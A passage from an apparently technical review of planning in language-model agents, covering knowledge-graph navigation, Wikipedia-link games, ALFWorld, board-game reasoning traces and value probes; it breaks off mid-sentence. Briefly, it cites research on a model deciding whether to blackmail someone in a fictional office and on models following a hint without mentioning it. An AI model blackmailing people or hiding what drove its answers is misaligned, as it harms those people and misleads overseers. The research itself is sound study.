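Wang and colleagues looked at the first move to find out where runs go wrong. They call an action a myopic trap if it has one of the highest step scores but leads to a much worse part of the graph than some alternative. The agent may then have only a much longer path to the answer, or none. "Languages spoken" would be a trap in the Ada Reyes example if the graph offered no short way from Spanish to Portuguese. Wang and colleagues identified the traps from the graph and the step scores, without running any agent. They also required each question to have at least one other first move that led to the answer.

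They then measured trajectory coherence, meaning how well a run stays on an efficient path to the answer. In these experiments, a run makes its first error when it leaves every shortest path. In terms of the remaining distance *L*, that is the first step that fails to reduce *L* by one. At any point in a set of runs, one can count the share that are still free of errors. Two other measures are the average step at which the first error happens and the recovery rate, which is the share of runs that reach the answer after an error. The averages over the three question sets were:

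| Measure | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap at first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| First error (step) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovery | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The methods ranked in the same order on each question set. FLARE's trap rate, for example, ranged from 14.6% on WebQSP to 20.9% on GrailQA, and the greedy policy's ranged from 51.8% to 58.7%.

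The greedy policy's high trap rate follows partly from the definition of a trap. Traps are among the actions with the highest step scores, and the greedy policy picks actions by step score. The effect of a little lookahead is more informative. Looking just two steps ahead avoided most of the traps, cutting the trap rate by 32 points, and FLARE cut it by only another 6.

Beam search fell into traps more often than greedy choice, but it was more accurate on all three question sets. A method's trap rate is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

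The trap rates are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. On WebQSP, the greedy policy entered a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of first errors. If both figures applied to all the questions, at least 48.6% of runs would fail, so accuracy could not exceed 51.4%. But greedy choice scored between 73.8% and 81.4% on WebQSP, depending on the model and framework.

The most likely explanation is that the trap rate covers only questions that contain a trap, so it doesn't measure how often agents go wrong on questions in general. Another possibility is that models sometimes answer from memory instead of finding the answer in the graph. In one of the paper's baselines, a model answers without the graph and gets 63.3% on WebQSP. If many answers come from memory, accuracy is a poor measure of how well an agent navigates the graph.

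A low recovery rate may reflect the kind of errors a method makes as well as what it does afterwards, because no agent can recover from an error that cuts off every path to the answer. FLARE may recover more often than the greedy policy only because its errors are milder. A fair comparison would have to start both methods from the same state, just after the same error.

Experimenters can also use the traps to test the effect of the first move directly. They can run the same question twice, forcing the agent to start once in a trap and once on a safe link, and then let the agent choose the remaining moves. Any difference in success must come from the first move. If the trap cuts off every path to the answer, even a perfect planner is certain to fail. Traps that leave a longer path open are more informative, because an agent that fails after one of them could still have reached the answer.

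Errors in the answer key affect all these measures. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked samples from 16 question sets. They judged the answers correct for 52% of 100 WebQSP questions, 49.3% of 300 CWQ questions and 30% of 60 GrailQA questions. One WebQSP question asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, but the key gives 2005. Another asks who is president of Peru now, and the key names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

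GPT-4o with FLARE scored 93.9% on WebQSP in Plan-on-Graph. If the sample is typical, then on at least 42% of all questions it must have matched an answer in the key that Zhang and colleagues would reject. We can still compare methods, because even a wrong answer is a specific node in the graph that an agent can reach or miss. But the key also determines which moves count as errors. An agent that looks for a place when asked about Andy Murray is reading the question correctly, but the experiment could still record its first move as a trap.

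### Cost and remaining failures

FLARE calls the model many times before each action. Wang and colleagues measured what two of its cost-saving parts contribute, the limit of eight candidates and the memory of graded paths. The accuracy figures match those for Llama-3.1-8B in Think-on-Graph, averaged over the three question sets:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full FLARE | 74.9% | 21,000 |
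| No limit on candidates | 69.5% | 15,000 |
| No limit on candidates, larger budget | 75.4% | 61,000 |
| No memory | 74.6% | 34,000 |
| No memory, budget close to full FLARE's | 72.7% | 22,000 |

Without the limit, the simulations spread over too many options, and FLARE needs almost three times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. The memory matters less. Removing it while holding the budget roughly constant lowered the score by 4.9 points on CWQ and made no difference on WebQSP.

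To check whether FLARE does better only because it uses more tokens, Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of tokens used. The greedy policy used the fewest tokens but gained almost nothing from using more. Beam search and lookahead improved at first and then levelled off well below FLARE. These results are good evidence that how an agent uses its tokens matters. They don't show how FLARE compares with a model that uses the same number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning, because none of the four models had the training in extended reasoning that later models have.

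Wang and colleagues also read 50 failed runs for each method and question set and gave each run one main cause. For greedy choice and beam search, the most common cause was an early move that looked good but ruined or badly damaged the chances of success. Under FLARE, this cause made up a much smaller share of failures, and most of the remaining failures were loops, in which the agent kept returning to places it had already visited, or runs that stopped too soon. When one cause's share of failures falls, the shares of the others rise even if their numbers stay the same. The categories also overlap. For example, an early bad move may lead to a dead end, and whoever reads the run has to decide which to record.

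### Newer models on Wikipedia links

Loops are also common in a similar test with much newer models. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models play a game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. At each turn, the model sees the titles of the current page, the target, the pages it has visited and up to 50 links, then picks one link. It can make up to 30 clicks in all, and no planner runs simulations for it. The game uses a set of 549,232 pages with a path from every page to every other, so *L* is always finite and no click is irreversible, although the model can run out of clicks.

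The difficulty depends on the length of the shortest path, which is three or four clicks in easy games, five or six in medium ones and seven or eight in hard ones. Success rates for four of the models were:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7.0% |

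The newer models seem to plan more than one click ahead. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that both models often wrote out plans several steps long. A common strategy was to head first for a broad topic with many links, as people tend to do. When a plan failed, both models often returned to pages they had already visited. They nearly always noted this in their written reasoning, but often kept going back and forth until they ran out of clicks.

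Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of hard games and won a tenth of those, but it won every hard game in which it did not revisit a page. This doesn't prove that revisiting pages causes losses, because a game in which the model doesn't find the target quickly lasts longer and gives it more chances to revisit a page.

This differs from what Wang and colleagues report for the 2024 models, whose greedy runs went wrong within the first two steps on average. It looks more like the failures that remained under FLARE. Newer models may do some of the planner's work in their own reasoning, which would leave them with the problems that FLARE does not solve either. But the tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

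Ziomek and colleagues also tried to improve the step scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for picking the link with the shortest remaining path to the target and 0 for any other link. A model that learned this perfectly would win every game by choosing greedily. Training raised Qwen's success rate from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games and from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium ones, but the rate stayed at zero on hard games.

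The small model did not learn correct scores for distant targets. Its training used only 1,000 pairs of pages, all at most six clicks apart, so it included no examples as long as the hard games.

### Household tasks and trained agents

Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, on 200 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, and compared it with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The success rates were:

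| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3% |
| Reflexion | 64.2% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with tree search, committing to the full plan | 73.5% |
| Reasoning policy trained by reinforcement learning | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

FLARE leads the trained policy by 0.4 points, or less than one task in 200. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a success rate near 78% is about 3 points, so the two are effectively tied. FLARE's 4.3-point lead over ordinary tree search could also be chance, so it is weak evidence for replanning after every action. Its 16.5-point lead over ReAct is too large to attribute to chance.

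Wang and colleagues take these results as further support for their view that coherent behaviour over long tasks requires explicit planning mechanisms. The near tie fits poorly with their claim that this planning must happen during the task. The trained policy did about as well as the full planner, though by their own classification it had only partial lookahead and partial value propagation. The results support a weaker claim, that planning during the task can bring an untrained agent up to the level of a trained one.

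Other work on training makes the stronger claim less plausible. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* reported 90.8% on ALFWorld with a trained Qwen2.5-7B in 2025. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.1% with the same model and 90.1% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. None of these agents uses tree search during the task.

The scores of 77.8 and 96.1 aren't directly comparable, because published ALFWorld scores come from different models, training budgets, test procedures and sets of tasks. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) lists several such scores and warns against ranking its own results against them. The same method can score very differently under different conditions. ReAct scored 61.3% with GPT-4o-mini in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but only 38.8% with the newer GPT-5.4-mini in an October 2026 experiment that allowed 30 steps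 per task. Even so, the trained agents show that a small model can solve nearly all of these tasks without searching as it goes.

The method of Du and colleagues also shows how similar training can be to planning. After the agent takes a few actions, the training program runs the rest of the task several times from the state the agent has reached, and uses the share of successes as the estimated value of that state. Suppose four of eight attempts reach a state from which three in four runs succeed, and the other four reach a state from which one in four succeeds. The average value is 0.5, so the early actions that led to the better state score +0.25 and the others score −0.25. Training then makes the higher-scoring actions more likely.

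FLARE's backward update does much the same thing, but it uses a model's grades where the training uses real outcomes, and FLARE repeats the work for every decision. The training starts near the end of a known successful run and moves the starting point back as the agent improves, so the agent never has to learn a long task all at once. Unlike FLARE, the training needs successful example runs and a great deal of practice in the environment.

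Wang and colleagues also report that FLARE makes its first error later than the other methods in ALFWorld, but "first error" means something different there. On the knowledge graphs, it is the first step that is not on any shortest path, even if the detour is harmless. In ALFWorld, it is the first irreversible error, after which the agent can no longer complete the task. The trip to the empty fridge in the egg task would count as an error only under the knowledge-graph definition.

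Early irreversible errors should be rare in ALFWorld, because an agent can pick up again almost anything it puts down. Wang and colleagues say, however, that some plausible actions there lead to dead ends. Even if running out of steps counts as a dead end, an agent with 50 steps for a six-step task could waste 44 and still succeed. The ALFWorld results therefore can't confirm the knowledge-graph findings about small early mistakes.

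### Lookahead without a perfect simulator

Like the lookahead policy in the proofs, FLARE has access to the true transitions. On a knowledge graph, it can read up to three links ahead before it moves, while the greedy agent is given only the links from its current node. In ALFWorld, the true transition function would be an even bigger advantage, since it would reveal what is in the fridge before the agent opened it. Part of FLARE's lead over greedy choice may therefore come from this extra information.

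Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, tested a planner that predicts the results of its actions. For each proposed action, a language model writes the observation it expects, and an evaluator scores that outcome from 0 to 100, with lower scores being better. The planner then gives each action a weight proportional to exp(−score/10). For example, made-up scores of 20, 30 and 50 would give weights of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. In a final call, the model receives the predictions and weights and chooses what to do. The agent looks only one step ahead and replans after every action. It also keeps notes on what worked, what failed and which predictions were wrong.

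They compared this planner with ReAct and with Imagine-then-Plan, another method that looks ahead by imagining outcomes. The success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with one attempt each, were:

| Model | ReAct | Imagine-then-Plan | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1% | 32.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9% | 6.7% | 28.4% |

Lookahead can thus help in ALFWorld without a perfect simulator, although some of the gain in the last column may come from the notes. With Qwen3.5-9B, however, Imagine-then-Plan cut the success rate by more than half. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, neither planner beat ReAct with that model. Qwen3.5-9B was the weakest of the three models on ALFWorld to begin with, and poor predictions would explain why looking ahead sometimes made it perform worse.

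## Do written reasoning traces decide the move? A board-game experiment

In the Wikipedia game, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 often wrote out plans several clicks long. A model that writes such a plan may still choose its next move for other reasons. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a board game to test whether models' written plans determine their moves. They turned the models' written reasoning into search trees and checked which parts of the trees best predicted the moves. They also deleted parts of the reasoning to see whether the moves changed. They conclude that the models write about future moves but don't use that lookahead to choose their next move.

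### From reasoning text to search trees

The game is four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. Chen and colleagues chose it partly because it is less common online than chess or Go, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves.

Twenty-seven models, most of them from 2025, played a tournament of 1,404 games, four for each pair. Different effort settings of the same model count as separate models. Full reasoning traces were available for 14 of the 27, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, and these 14 produced 9,696 traces. For the other 13, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers release at most a summary of the reasoning.

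GPT-5 then read each trace and listed every move the model had considered, which gives a tree of moves. The model's own possible moves are at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, the model's answers to those at depth 3, and so on. Suppose a model writes that it could play at (2,4) or (0,3), and that the opponent might answer (2,4) by blocking at (1,3) or (2,2). The tree then has two moves at depth 1 and two at depth 2, both of them replies to (2,4).

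To check the extraction, an annotator converted 140 traces into trees by hand. GPT-5 produced the same tree in 75% of cases, and half of the trees that differed were off by at most one move. It got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of cases and did not systematically miss deep moves. A simple program that searched for coordinates would have overcounted moves, because models also name squares when they describe the board. It found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while the annotator marked only 6.3 as moves under consideration.

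### Depth, breadth and human players

The trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 depending on the model, with a mean of 1.78. The 140 hand-transcribed traces contained 800 first moves (nearly six per trace), 186 replies (between one and two per trace) and 164 moves at greater depths.

Models that built larger trees tended to win more games. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. This is good evidence that extra deliberation helps, though the higher setting may also help in ways that don't show up in the tree, such as by making the model read the board more carefully.

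When Chen and colleagues used depth and breadth together to predict win rates, breadth (the number of first moves considered) was a significant predictor and depth was not. But the two tend to rise together, and 14 data points are too few to separate their effects well, so the result doesn't show that looking deeper is useless.

The comparable depth for people playing the same game is 4 to 6, according to van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They could not observe people's search trees, so they fitted a search program to people's moves and measured how far ahead the fitted program looked. They caution that the program plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths. The gap between people and language models may therefore be smaller than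 the measured one.

Chen and colleagues also say that human performance depends primarily on deep search, a stronger claim than the human data support. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play over five sessions, and the players gained an average of 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating system best known from chess. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. In another experiment, people given more time per move planned more deeply but played no better.

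### Four rules for choosing a move from a tree

Chen and colleagues compared four simple rules for turning a tree into a move, to find out how much of the tree a language model uses. All four rules score a board position *s* with the same formula, *h*(*s*), which counts useful patterns, such as two or three pieces in an unobstructed line, and subtracts the opponent's patterns from the player's own. It also adds a bonus for pieces near the centre. Chen and colleagues estimated the weight of each pattern separately for each language model and rule.

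The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and passes those scores back:

- *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*), if the trace goes no further than *s*
- *V*(*s*) = the highest *V* among the next positions, if it is the model's turn
- *V*(*s*) = the lowest *V* among the next positions, if it is the opponent's turn

The myopic rule sets *V*(*s*) = *h*(*s*) for the position after the first move and does not use anything later. It is a step-wise greedy policy restricted to the moves in the trace. The discounted rule gives weight 1 − γ to *h*(*s*) and weight γ to the value passed back from the next positions. The no-tree rule scores every legal move with *h*, without using the trace.

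In an invented example, a trace mentions moves A and B, with two replies to each:

| First move | *h* after the move | *h* after each reply | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4, 2 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |

The myopic rule picks A. The full-tree rule assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so it picks B. The discounted rule gives A a value of 5 − 9γ and B a value of 3 − 2γ, so it switches from A to B when γ exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29). If there were also a legal move C with *h* = 6 that the trace never mentioned, the no-tree rule would pick C.

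Each rule gives a move a probability proportional to exp *V*. In the example, move A has a probability of 88% under the myopic rule and 0.7% under the full-tree rule. If the language model plays A, that turn is strong evidence for the myopic rule. Chen and colleagues combined this evidence across all of each model's usable turns.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When Chen and colleagues fitted γ to the data, it was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the rules that used the tree, so the list of first moves carried information about the choice, especially for models that considered only a few moves.

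Two checks support the comparison. When Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves with one of the two rules, their method identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 models. They also repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula that did not rely on patterns known to matter to people. The myopic rule again fitted every model better, but γ stayed above zero for three of them: 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example above, a γ of 0.44 would change the choice from A to B.

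The name "myopic" is slightly misleading because the rule's pattern score can include some information about the future, as the step scores discussed earlier can. If the opponent has three in an open line, the formula can subtract a large amount, so a move that fails to block the line scores badly even though the rule doesn't simulate a reply. Chen and colleagues found that models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

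The full-tree rule can also mislead when a trace explores some moves more deeply than others. Suppose move A scores 5 and move B scores 3, and the trace mentions one reply to A, which lowers A's score to 2, but no reply to B. The full-tree rule then picks B. But the opponent would also get to reply to B, which might lower B's score to 1. A language model that studied its favourite move most closely could therefore look myopic even if it had used what it found.

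Uneven trees must have been common. The hand-transcribed traces contain 186 replies to 800 first moves, so more than three quarters of the first moves had no reply. The check with artificial moves does not address this, because it only distinguishes between moves generated by the two rules. A fairer comparison would use only turns in which the trace includes replies to every first move.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

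The deletion experiment avoids this problem because it needs no scoring formula. Chen and colleagues ran it on three of the reasoning models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace by its role, the first move it belonged to and the depth of every move it mentioned. The researchers then cut paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the reasoning model as its own finished reasoning and asked for a move. The reasoning model could write at most 64 tokens, so it had almost no room to redo the analysis.

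Removing only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move in 0.0% to 2.1% of turns. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), that reasoning models settle on a decision early in the trace and that later text has little effect on it.

The next step was to remove everything about one first move as well, which Chen and colleagues call a branch. These are the shares of turns in which the move changed:

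| Change to the trace | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unchosen branch removed | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Chosen branch removed | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Chosen branch removed, shallow paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Deeper paragraphs restored as well | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The second row shows that the reasoning affects the move and is not just a justification written after the model has chosen. But two of the models played the same move in most turns even without the branch. They may have based it on the opening paragraphs, where they describe the board and look for threats, or on the position alone.

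Chen and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that deep lookahead has a negligible effect. Once the shallow paragraphs were restored, the models nearly always returned to their original move, and adding deeper paragraphs made little difference.

The last row is a weaker test than it seems, because the procedure restored only paragraphs in which every simulated move was an opponent's reply. A sentence such as "if I play (1,4), they must block at (1,5)" mentions moves at two depths, so any paragraph containing it was left out in both conditions. The third row is better evidence, because the models still chose the same move in at least 95% of turns when nearly all the lookahead in the chosen branch was missing.

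### What the shallow paragraphs may contain

A paragraph counts as shallow if the only future moves it mentions are the model's own possible first moves. "So (1,4) gives me two ways to win and looks best" would count as shallow, even if the model needed several paragraphs of replies and counter-replies to reach that conclusion. Similarly, someone can copy the right total from a long sum after the working has been erased, but that doesn't show the working was unnecessary.

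The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick its move without rereading the deep lookahead. It doesn't show whether the model could have written the same shallow paragraphs without that lookahead. The prediction results give some reason to think it could, because if its verdicts had been based on good deep analysis, the full-tree rule should have predicted moves better. But uneven trees may have put that rule at a disadvantage.

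Deep analysis will also often lead to the same move as the first impression, and removing it then doesn't change the move, whether or not the model used it. The most informative turns are those where the model first favours one move in the trace and then rejects it because of the opponent's possible reply. The deletion results pool these turns with all the others.

A more direct test would cut the trace just before the lookahead starts and have the model continue without simulating replies. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used a similar method on other decisions, including whether to blackmail someone in a fictional office. They removed a sentence, had the model rewrite the rest of the trace many times and compared the outcomes. Models often brought the missing idea back later, so the researchers also separately analysed the runs in which it never returned. In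 those runs, removing a sentence that formed a plan had a relatively large effect. They also found that sentences inserted from elsewhere affected decisions much less than sentences the model had produced in that context, so artificial edits can understate how much reasoning matters.

Another of their experiments shows that a hint can still influence a model's answer after the hint is removed. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B a multiple-choice question with a hint towards a wrong answer and kept traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint and let the model continue from longer and longer pieces of those traces. The share of wrong answers that matched the hint rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise. Deep lookahead could similarly affect the shallow paragraphs after it, and deleting the lookahead would not undo that effect.

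Other resampling results are closer to Chen and colleagues' view. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that, in two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, sentences that stated plans or expressed uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences that contained calculations.

### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that models fail at value propagation. A model may write that a reply is disastrous without lowering its estimate of the move that allows it, especially if many paragraphs separate the two. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) provide some indirect support in *LinTree*. They treat a reasoning trace as a search tree flattened into a line of text, and find that models reason better when each step explicitly identifies the step it continues from.

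Training can teach language models to use written search, so any such failure is not built into them. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a chess model trained on search trees written out as text. In one position, the model's direct evaluation favoured a losing or drawing move, while its written search found the only winning one. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviews similar work, including models that learned from written search traces in board games and improved with a larger search budget. Ordinary reasoning models may have had little training that rewarded them for using deep lines correctly.

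A second explanation is that models learn to recognise good moves from patterns and then write lookahead that contributes little. In an example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that a three-by-three game board had one empty square, when it had six, and still chose an optimal move. It can't have found that move by searching accurately from the board it described. One example could be luck, but it shows that a correct move is poor evidence that the reasoning written before it is correct.

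The third explanation is that ignoring deep lookahead is sensible. If a model predicts each move correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a line of four predicted moves will be entirely correct only 41% of the time. A model that has learned this from experience should give such lines little weight.

Giving the models deep lines that a game-solving program has checked could help separate these explanations. If a model followed lines that it knew to be reliable, distrust would be the likelier explanation. If it still ignored them, it would more likely be failing to pass values back or relying on patterns out of habit. Researchers could also measure the accuracy of the lookahead in the existing traces, since the distrust explanation requires deep predictions to be wrong fairly often.

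### Other games and newer models

The evidence from chess is mixed, and it comes mostly from models without long reasoning traces. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini explain its moves in 200 endgame puzzles. After direct mentions of the moves were removed, a model tried to predict each move from the board and the explanation. It correctly predicted 37.9% of moves from explanations written as calculations and 39.8% from brief ones, so the longer calculations did not make the moves easier to predict.

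Explanations could still influence a choice, even when irrelevant. Qwen2.5-32B ranked the correct move among its top three in 40% of 50 puzzles without an explanation, but in only 22% when given a calculation from a different puzzle. As in four-in-a-row, the text affected the choice, but this does not mean that the model followed the calculation.

Four-in-a-row is also an unusual task for a language model agent. The whole board is visible, a good pattern score helps a lot in choosing a move, and most of the lookahead is about what an opponent will do. Deep lookahead might matter more in software repair, where the agent may be unable to judge a first step without working out what it leads to.

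Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released since the tournament. Chen and colleagues have published their code and game logs, so others could run it on newer models with open traces. Only the developers could run it on most closed models, because outsiders cannot see the traces to delete paragraphs from them.

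## Better actions that the network represents but does not choose

A model can also weigh consequences in its internal computations, after reading a prompt and before producing its first word. If an agent chooses badly, it may not have worked out where its actions lead, or it may have done so and chosen on some other basis. A puzzle from 2024 gives a clear example of the first, and an experiment from November 2026 gives evidence of the second.

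### The path-star problem

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle in which only the first step requires foresight. A model reads a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre, and has to write the path to the end of one arm. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

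- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model receives the nine links in random order and must write the path from 4 to 7. The path is easy to find by working backwards, because the only link into 7 comes from 2 and the only link into 2 comes from 8, so the first step is 8. When the model works forwards from 4, nothing about 8, 9 or 5 shows which of them leads to 7.

In standard next-token training, the model predicts each number of the answer while seeing the correct numbers before it. Once it sees 8, it can predict 2 by finding the link that starts at 8, and it can predict 7 in the same way. Training on these predictions doesn't help it learn to trace an arm back from its end. Only the first step requires that, and the training signal for that step depends only on whether the final result is right, so a method that gets all but one of the lookups right scores no better than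 a guess.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style model, GPT-2 Large and Mamba (which has a different architecture) on 200,000 examples of each graph shape. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the first step about as accurately as random guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end. Training them to write the path backwards from the target largely solved the problem, so the networks could do the necessary lookups.

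Later work narrowed the result. Frydenlund found the same failure when a model was trained only on the first step, so the easy predictions do not directly interfere with learning that step. A small model could solve the puzzle when the links of each arm were kept in order and the question came before the graph. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) then showed that ordinary next-token training works on small graphs if it includes easier versions of the problem, such as shorter arms or targets partway along an arm. These methods worked less well on larger graphs.

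Another remedy is to train the model to predict further ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two arms in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. Accuracy stayed at 50% with next-token training but rose to 100% when the model predicted one extra token during training, although it still wrote one token at a time when tested. For a simplified network, they proved that this training produces a backward search, in which the first layer finds the target and the second finds the node that links to it.

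Next-token training can also succeed without such help. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise one large graph instead of reading a new one in each prompt. The models then chose the right first step towards targets whose paths they had never practised, with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The numbers representing the first and last nodes of an arm had become similar, so one comparison could replace the search. A score for the first step can therefore reflect the end of the path, as the objection from accurate action values requires.

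### Reading action values from hidden states

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of information in agents that chose badly. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B (both 2024) and GPT-OSS-20B (2025).

In one environment, the agent had 24 steps to cross a 5×5 grid with hidden obstacles. It could see only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 12.6% of maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 54.6% and Qwen2.5-32B on 58.1%. In the other environment, WebShop, the agent had 15 steps to make a purchase and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the request.

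Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to predict something about the situation. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known answers and leave the model itself unchanged. In the grid, the probe was

*v* = *Wh* + *b*,

where *h* is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and *v* contains four predicted values, one for each direction.

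The true value of a move was minus the length of the shortest path from the new cell to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. Unlike the remaining distance *L*, this uses only what the agent has seen. In one run, the agent was at (1,1), the goal was at (1,4), and the agent had just seen an obstacle directly ahead at (1,2). The three open moves compare as follows:

| Move | Distance ignoring obstacles | Shortest path on known map | Value |
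|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Down | 4 | 6 | −6 |

The agent went right. The baseline for the probe was Manhattan distance, which ignores obstacles and so cannot show here that going down is worse. The probe still ranked moves well where a known obstacle made this baseline misleading, so it was detecting more than the direction of the goal.

WebShop has no map from which to calculate values, so Luo and colleagues estimated them by having the same model finish the task 40 times after clicking on a product and averaging the rewards. They did this for the agent's preferred product and for up to two others that it sometimes chose. The probe predicted which of two products had the higher average from the difference between their hidden states in the prompt. The baseline, TF-IDF, ranked products by the words they shared with the request, giving more weight to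 rare words. It was hard to beat because matching descriptions is a large part of the task.

Averaging over forty runs leaves some noise in these values. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.09, so the experiment may label the wrong product as better when two products are nearly equally good.

### When the probe is right and the agent is wrong

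Luo and colleagues compared the agent's choice with the probe's at the same decisions:

| Environment and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
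| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probe found the best move in at least 95% of cases where the agent did not. In WebShop, the agents picked the better product about half the time, while the probe was right more than 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

The gap shows that the hidden state contains enough information to rank the actions, but not that the network itself has ranked them. A separate probe could recover the whole known map from the hidden state in 72% to 80% of grid positions, so the value probe may have derived part of its ranking from facts about the map. A linear probe can't compute shortest paths in general, but on a 5×5 grid a few rough rules can approximate them well.

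Unlike either baseline, the probe was also trained on examples. In WebShop, these came from thousands of completed shopping runs, from which the probe, but not the agent, could learn what kinds of product tend to lead to a good purchase. A fairer baseline would be a probe trained on the same examples but given only the words of the prompt, or the hidden states of an untrained network.

Other researchers have also read expected rewards from hidden states. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses such a probe in reinforcement learning in place of a separate value model. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the expected value of the current state to a small set of neurons. Both papers estimate how well a model is likely to do from its current state, whereas Luo and colleagues compare the actions available to it.

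### Steering by represented value

If the network uses the value information, changing that information should change its choices. Luo and colleagues first changed the hidden state so that the probe would read a higher value for the better action. This had little effect on the agent's preferences. Such a change can alter the probe's reading without altering the information the network uses to choose.

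They then measured how hidden states change when the situation itself changes. For the grid, they wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was free in one prompt and blocked in the other. Each pair gave a change in the distances read by the probe, Δ*v*, and a change in the hidden state, Δ*h*. From many pairs, they fitted a matrix *B* such that

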